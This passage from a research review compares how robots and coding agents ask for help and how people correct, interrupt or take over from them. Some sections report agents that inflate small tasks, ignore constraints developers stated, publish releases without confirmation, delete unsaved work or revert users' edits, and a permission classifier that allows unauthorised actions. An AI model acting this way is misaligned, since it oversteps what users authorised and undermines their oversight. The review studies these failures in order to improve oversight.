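*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) points out that as a fleet grows, its operator can no longer tell which robot most needs help. Robot-gated methods, in which the robots decide when to ask, can help. In the *ThriftyDAgger* user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between the robots' requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots constantly and didn't play.

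| Method | Takeovers | Tasks completed | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | Not applicable |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Frequent requests from SafeDAgger hurt both the robots' work and the person's. But needless requests are hard to avoid when failures are rare. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), an automatic trigger for corrections was accurate 71 to 83% of the time. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time, whether or not the robot is about to fail, and the robot is about to fail in 5 of 100 situations. The detector catches four of the five failures but also makes 19 needless requests. A stricter threshold would reduce those requests but miss more failures. Missing more failures may be acceptable if the robot is folding towels, but not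 if it is carrying something hot near a person.

A robot can also consider whether a person's help is likely to be useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot on simulated missions to predict both how well it would do alone and how much a person would help. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored outdoors, while also checking its object labels. A simpler version asked for help whenever the robot had barely moved or found no new area for about ten seconds.

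| Measure | No requests | Simple rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of requests | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The differences between the learned requests and the simple rule were all statistically significant, but people didn't trust the robot more or find its requests more useful. Most participants were novices, so experienced operators might benefit less.

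In larger fleets, robots may have to wait for help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors. Its method usually sends help to stuck robots first, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of getting stuck. Supervisors stay with each robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. The method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human time as the alternatives, but its advantage was small in a test with four real arms and two people. *Fleet-DAgger* also assumes that people can switch between robots instantly, which leaves out the time they need to understand a new situation.

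Many requests can also arrive at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars can treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

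A budget based on past situations wouldn't have prevented this, because the power cut put many cars in unusual situations at once. A fleet needs spare human capacity for such events, and each robot needs something safe to do while it waits.

### What the robot never asks about

A robot that asks for help also selects the cases it learns from. Suppose it does 1,000 tasks. It is confident in 900 of them and gets 45 of those wrong. It asks for help with the other 100, of which it would have got 50 wrong alone. It learns from the person's answers in those 100 cases, but it can learn from the 45 confident errors only if someone happens to notice and report them. If training reduces the 50 errors to 10 and the 45 remain, the confident errors' share of all the mistakes the robot would make alone rises from 47% to 82%.

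The robot can also learn less from a person's silence than it could in a human-gated system. The person is busy until the robot calls them, so their silence mostly reflects the robot's confidence. A robot using ThriftyDAgger that has often carried coffee over a laptop and always reached the coaster would have no reason to ask for help, because the route is familiar and the estimated chance of success is high.

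Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, partly correct for this selection. Their robot predicts a range for the person's action and asks for help when the range is wide. Whenever it receives feedback, it updates the width q:

q′ = q + (γ/p)(err − α)

Here err is 1 if the person's action fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, γ is the step size and p is the probability of receiving feedback in that situation. If feedback arrives only 10% of the time, each piece counts ten times as much. When the person changed how they did a task, this robot asked more often than one that relied on disagreement between policies, and learned the new behaviour faster.

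Reweighting can't help if p is zero, so somebody has to check some of the confident cases too, possibly many of them. In the example, a random check of 45 of the 900 confident tasks would find only about two errors. KnowNo avoids this selection problem during calibration because it uses a random sample that includes cases where the robot wouldn't ask. If it recalibrated using only the questions it had asked, it would lose its guarantee.

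How a robot phrases its question also limits what it can learn. The two models that Pathak and Krishna studied most closely mostly asked the person to confirm a cause the model already favoured, and never asked what had gone wrong. KnowNo has the person choose from a list, and if the list leaves out the right option, the person can only stop the robot.

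## Do these findings hold for software agents?

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. People also correct these agents, stop them and take over from them. The most detailed records of this come from coding agents, which read, write and run the code in a repository (the folder holding a project's files and their history).

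Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, mention an agent that had to let one column of a database accept empty values. The agent turned this small change into a full migration workflow. A developer in this position could delete the extra code, interrupt the agent, make the change by hand, or keep approving the agent's actions without reading them. Each of these acts has a rough physical counterpart:

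| With a robot | With a software agent | What the user chooses between | What it costs the user | Is the user watching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Editing the agent's work | Any version of the file, including the agent's | Seconds to delete code, often much longer to rewrite it | Yes, but often only after the agent has finished |
| Emergency stop | Interrupting the agent | Stopping it or letting it continue | One key press, plus any work that is lost | Yes |
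| Takeover | Doing a step by hand | Doing the step or explaining it again | The time the step takes | Yes, for that step |
| Silence | Approving without reading | Reading the request first or just approving it | Almost nothing | Often not |

### Edits, interruptions and steps done by hand

Losey and colleagues infer what a push means from its force and from the assumption that arms move smoothly. Neither works for code. A developer can delete three hundred lines with one command and then spend an hour finding a single wrong character, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it mattered. A change to one line is also no reason to make smaller changes to the lines next to it, although a file elsewhere may well need to change.

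An edit shows exactly what the person put in place of the agent's work, but people often delete the work without replacing it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, traced the code that agents wrote in public projects and found that developers deleted about 30% of it before committing their changes (saving them to the project's history). The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code never reappeared in any form. A deletion like this resembles an emergency stop more than a push, because the agent can infer that the code was worse than nothing but not what would have been better.

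Interrupting an agent takes one key press, but it can still waste work. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 people who regularly used coding agents. The interviewees found that if they let an agent continue in the wrong direction, its errors might spread, but restarting it threw away progress they had already checked.

When an interface attaches a drawback to stopping an agent, such as lost work, an interruption is stronger evidence that the plan is harmful, and the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is safe. In the earlier stop-button example, the plan was equally likely to be worth 1 or −2 to the person, and halting was worth 0. Suppose stopping also throws away work worth 1. A person with β = 1 now stops a harmful plan 73% of the time instead of 88%. If the person stops the plan, the probability that it is harmful rises from 50% to 86%, compared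 with 77% when no work is lost. If they let it continue, that probability falls to 23%, compared with 14% when no work is lost.

A developer who takes over a step from a coding agent works in a familiar editor, so awkward controls are much less of a problem than for someone steering a gripper with a 3D mouse. But while a robot records every movement the person makes during a takeover, a coding agent usually receives only the finished change. It may have no record of which files the developer read first or what they tried and abandoned.

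### Approval without reading

Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Suppose 5% of the actions an agent proposes are harmful, and a user who reads every request approves 99% of the harmless ones and 10% of the harmful ones. An approved action then has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If the user reads only 30% of the requests and approves the rest automatically, that chance is 3.7%. A refused action has an 83% chance of being harmful in both cases, because the user refuses only requests they have read.

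People also approve an agent's work without deciding how the agent should do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users made 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. When a user accepts a working program, the agent learns little about whether they like how it is written.

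Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each risky action. The classifier can also treat approval as covering more than the user agreed to. It allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

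When auto mode blocks an action, Claude also receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the model and escalates to the user. This limit is the safer part of the design because it still works if the model ignores the instruction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, records that users can pause or stop Claude Code at any time. The existence of this control doesn't show whether the model might try to avoid being stopped.

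### How often do people step in?

Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, whose developers had chosen to log their work with a tool called Entire. A turn starts with a message from the user and includes everything the agent does in response. The researchers counted three events in the Claude Code sessions, which made up about 69% of the data:

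| Event | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Claude stops to ask the user a question | About 3% |
| The user interrupts | 4.5% |
| The user pushes back in their next message | 45.7% |

Pushing back means correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something doesn't work. A language model sorted the messages into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

Users pushed back after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so the agent had often finished before anybody could object. Most software corrections are therefore more like those in the early work by Jain and colleagues, in which a robot improved on its next attempt, than like a push that changes a movement in progress. Some corrections report a failure rather than a new preference, as when a developer says that a button is still broken.

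The sample is far from typical. The developers volunteered to publish their sessions, and about 16% came from Entire's own repository. Sessions that users abandoned without committing anything usually did not reach the dataset, so the worst sessions are probably missing.

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of the same dataset, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. They report that 91.49% of visible resolutions required the developer to push back. Because the study looked for episodes in which a developer objected, this figure does not show that agents almost never fix their own mistakes.

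Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49% (about 8.5% of all episodes), the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. But the researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected, so the data leave out mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained. They also leave out cases where developers quietly fixed the code themselves, so takeovers are probably more common than 5.52%.

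Experience changes how people supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. But experienced users let it run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

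That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent longer turns, with more opportunities to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, each message led to about five actions when the classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and about twelve when it rated the user an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code. But if experienced users' turns were longer in the same proportion, they would contain 2.4 times as many actions and only 1.8 times as many interruptions, so experienced users would interrupt less often per action.

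In the tunnel study with a simulated robot, novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators. Anthropic's figures don't contradict this, because they measure how often people interrupt rather than how long they wait once something has gone wrong.

The two sources disagree about how often the agent asks for clarification. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in their sessions. The difference may come from the users, the tasks or how each group counted questions.

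### Do agents notice when the user edits the code?

A robot arm can measure a push directly, but a coding agent may not notice that a file has changed since the agent last read it. This matters because users often edit the code too. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from Baumann and colleagues and found that users had changed the code in 59% of sessions.

They then tested how agents respond, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. For each task, they ran three models to find the part of the code that mattered. A separate agent then wrote a small, plausible edit to that part that conflicted with the task. The edits averaged seven lines. The researchers checked that the edit didn't fix the bug and that a known correct fix no longer worked once the edit was in place. When the agent under test reached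 this code, their test software made the edit and sent a message presenting it as the user's. This could happen up to three times per task.

On average, the nine models' success rate was 7.7 percentage points lower with these edits than without them. The table shows five of the models. Its last column shows how often a model changed or removed the user's edit in tasks that it had solved alone but failed after the edits.

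| Model | Solved alone | Solved with conflicting edits | Failures in which it changed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 52.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 18.0% |

The two strongest models lost the least. Among the others, skill at working alone did not reliably predict the final ranking, since MiniMax M2.7 fell from third to eighth. Across all the models, the conflicting code remained in 63.3% of these failures.

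Two control experiments help explain the losses. Small edits that fitted the task changed the average by only 0.1 points across seven models, so the interruption itself did little harm. Sending the message without changing any code had no consistent effect. Telling the agent about a conflicting edit didn't reliably help. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points when the edit came without a message and 12 when it came with one.

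The results on harder tasks are less certain. Claude Opus 4.8 lost nothing on one set and 10 percentage points on another. But each set had only 25 tasks and the researchers ran each model twice, so 10 points is five attempts out of 50.

*SWE-Touch* tests whether an agent notices a change and can deal with a conflict. It doesn't test whether the agent can learn what the user wants, because the user is always wrong and the agent scores best by overruling them. If a real developer made the same edit because the requirements had changed, the agent should keep it, but the benchmark would count that as a failure. It also gives no credit for asking the developer which version they want.

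An agent trained only on this benchmark might therefore learn to undo its user's work. Tan and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of helpful, incomplete, ambiguous and conflicting edits, so that agents don't automatically accept or revert every edit.

### Learning from edits

*SWE-Touch* doesn't go beyond the current task, but an edit could also help the agent with the next one. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm for it called CIPHER. When a user edits a draft, the agent infers the preference behind the edit and uses it to write later drafts. CIPHER beat the alternatives on two tasks, but the language model GPT-4 simulated the user, and the researchers left tests with real people for later.

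A robot stores what it learns as weights on features, whereas a language model can describe it in a sentence. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that plans outreach and drafts emails, uses a language model to compare its version with the user's and summarise the difference. In one example, the user removed Tracy and Jack from a plan but kept Tanya and Adam, "who are both faculty members". The remark about faculty members is a guess at the user's reason, since Tracy and Jack may just have been on holiday. The same problem arises when a person pushes a robot arm away from both a laptop and the edge of a table, because either could be the reason for the push.

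When users edit emails, *DoubleAgents* tries to learn only from changes that reflect a lasting preference. The language model first checks whether an edit concerns format or style, and if the user only changed a date, the system learns nothing. Losey and colleagues' one-feature-at-a-time rule serves the same purpose. The drawback is that *DoubleAgents* will never learn a real preference about content, such as never offering a meeting on a Friday.

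A model can also be trained to copy the edited text, to prefer it to the original, or to produce text that needs less editing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses how algorithms can learn from edits as supervision, preferences and reward. The robot studies give a reason to be careful with copying, since Jain and colleagues' robot learned less well when it treated each improvement as an ideal demonstration. An edited email may not be ideal either, because someone in a hurry may fix one sentence and leave other problems alone.

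Approvals can also be training data. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding assistant that infers from a user's approval rate how often they want it to ask. In tests, when an invented user approved 95% of requests, the assistant skipped its planning check for low-risk work. It still stopped for security-sensitive files, whatever the user seemed to prefer. This limit is important because a 95% approval rate is close to the average for Claude Code users and may reflect fatigue as much as trust.

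### VibeTrace and going back to the mistake

Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace after their 12 interviews. It displays a coding agent's work as a graph of steps. The user can return to any earlier step, give the agent a new instruction, and continue from there on a new branch. The original branch stays visible, and the user keeps all the work done before that step.

VibeTrace users can return to an earlier point in a software agent's work and branch from there, whereas a robot can't undo a spilled cup of coffee. The user's choice of branch point also indicates where things went wrong, which a late takeover doesn't reveal. The two branches then show what happened with and without the correction from the same starting point.

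VibeTrace turns these corrections into skills, written instructions the agent can reuse. For instance, if a user sends the agent back to read the existing code before changing it, the skill would be to read existing code first, rather than the particular fix. One language model call estimates whether the feedback is reusable, informative and safe. Another describes when the lesson applies, what should change and how to proceed. A third estimates whether the new instruction is correct and would save time, tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and tool calls.

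The researchers let an agent learn from 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on 20 others, five times over:

| What the agent learned from | Tasks solved | Input tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 1.46 million | 1.29 cents |
| Its own work | 65% | 1.30 million | 1.20 cents |
| Its own work and feedback | 68% | 1.12 million | 1.09 cents |

The improvement from 65% to 68% is 0.6 of a task per run, which is well within the variation between runs. The saving in tokens is larger but also varied a lot. The feedback came from the benchmark's tests rather than from people. Whenever the tests failed, the researchers sent the agent back with the same hint, which told it to look more carefully for the root cause and make a minimal fix. An agent may therefore be able to use fewer tokens after being told when it was wrong, but the experiment doesn't show that VibeTrace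 can learn what a particular developer prefers.

The evidence for the display is stronger. In a test with 20 people, those who used the graph answered 95% of questions about an agent's work and errors correctly and took 44 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 100 seconds for those who used ordinary logs. People who can see what an agent did should also give it better corrections, but the test didn't measure that.

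### Which findings carry over?

| Finding or assumption from robotics | How it fares in software |
|---|---|
| People's corrections depend on what the machine did | Tested, using simulated users based on real sessions |
| Silence is weak evidence if nobody is watching | Fits the approval data, but not tested directly |
| People step in when progress stalls | Plausible by analogy |
| Accidental changes can teach the wrong preference | Plausible by analogy |
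| A missing feature leads to the wrong explanation | Plausible, but in a different form |
| Force and smoothness reveal what the person meant | Fails |
| The person wants the same thing throughout | Holds in most sessions |
| The person can stop the machine before it does harm | Often fails |

The best test of the first finding comes from *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which replayed recorded sessions with new agents. Simply resending the users' old messages wouldn't have worked. For example, a complaint that an agent committed its code too early would make no sense to an agent that had waited. Instead, a language model listed what each user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what led them to raise or drop each request. A simulated user then worked from this list.

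The researchers replayed 89 real sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. They scored each version on how much of the work it completed and how many messages it needed from the user. The version told to avoid those actions did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. With a simulator that stuck to the user's recorded messages, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The simulated replies were still only a rough match for the real ones, scoring 53 out of 100 for similarity. About half the replays also included a request for extra work that the real user never made.

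There is much less evidence on stalled progress. Kim and colleagues' simulated user gives up on a request if the agent makes no progress on it for several turns. This rule is similar to the progress model from *Q-OIL*, but they built it in and didn't test it separately. Baumann and colleagues found that some interruptions have a different cause. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and ask to start on it, although this action makes up only 0.1% of the total. The agent hasn't stalled in these cases, and the user has probably just seen the plan and wants a different one. People can rarely respond to a robot arm's plan in this way. Researchers could test the progress model by checking whether agents repeat commands or fail the same tests more often before an interruption than at other times in the same session.

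Unintended learning seems likely whenever one edit changes several things. A developer might fix a function while their editor automatically reformats the rest of the file, and the agent could conclude that the developer cares about the spacing. *DoubleAgents* filters out some edits for this reason. To measure the problem, researchers would have to ask people what they meant by each change and compare their answers with what the agent learned.

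Missing features take a different form in software agents because a language model can put almost any preference into words but may lack the information to identify the right one. If a developer removes a library because the company's lawyers rejected its licence, the repository may not record the reason, and the agent might conclude that the developer prefers to write everything by hand. This problem could also be harder to detect than it was for Bobu and colleagues' robot, since a language model can produce a reasonable explanation for nearly any edit.

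Users can avoid much of this guesswork by stating their reasons, but the agent also has to act on those reasons. In 38% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated explicitly. In 27%, it misread a request (some episodes involved both). Better inference from edits would help with misread requests, but an agent that ignores a written instruction already has the information it needs. In the robot experiments, by contrast, the main difficulty was working out what the person wanted.

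Most of the robot methods also assume that the person's objective stays fixed. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to look for sessions in which the user's goal changed. It found such changes in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 8.0% of the others. One user asked the agent to hide a command and later to remove it. A robot that treated both requests as evidence about one fixed objective might settle on something in between, which the user never wanted. *SWE-WhatIf* instead records what made the user drop a request, such as learning a new fact. A fixed objective is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a single session, as long as the agent gives an explicit change of plan priority over its earlier inferences.

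Assuming that someone can step in before any harm is done is more dangerous. A robot arm takes a few seconds to reach a laptop, while an agent can delete a file before its user has finished reading the command. But in Tang and colleagues' data, only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and about 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. In some of those 11, the agent published a release without confirmation or deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history.

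Returning to an earlier step, as in VibeTrace, can help fix a bad edit but can't unsend an email. Before an irreversible action like that, the agent has to ask, and the user has to read the question. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. If an agent could reliably recognise those actions and asked only about them, its user would get few enough requests to read each one properly.
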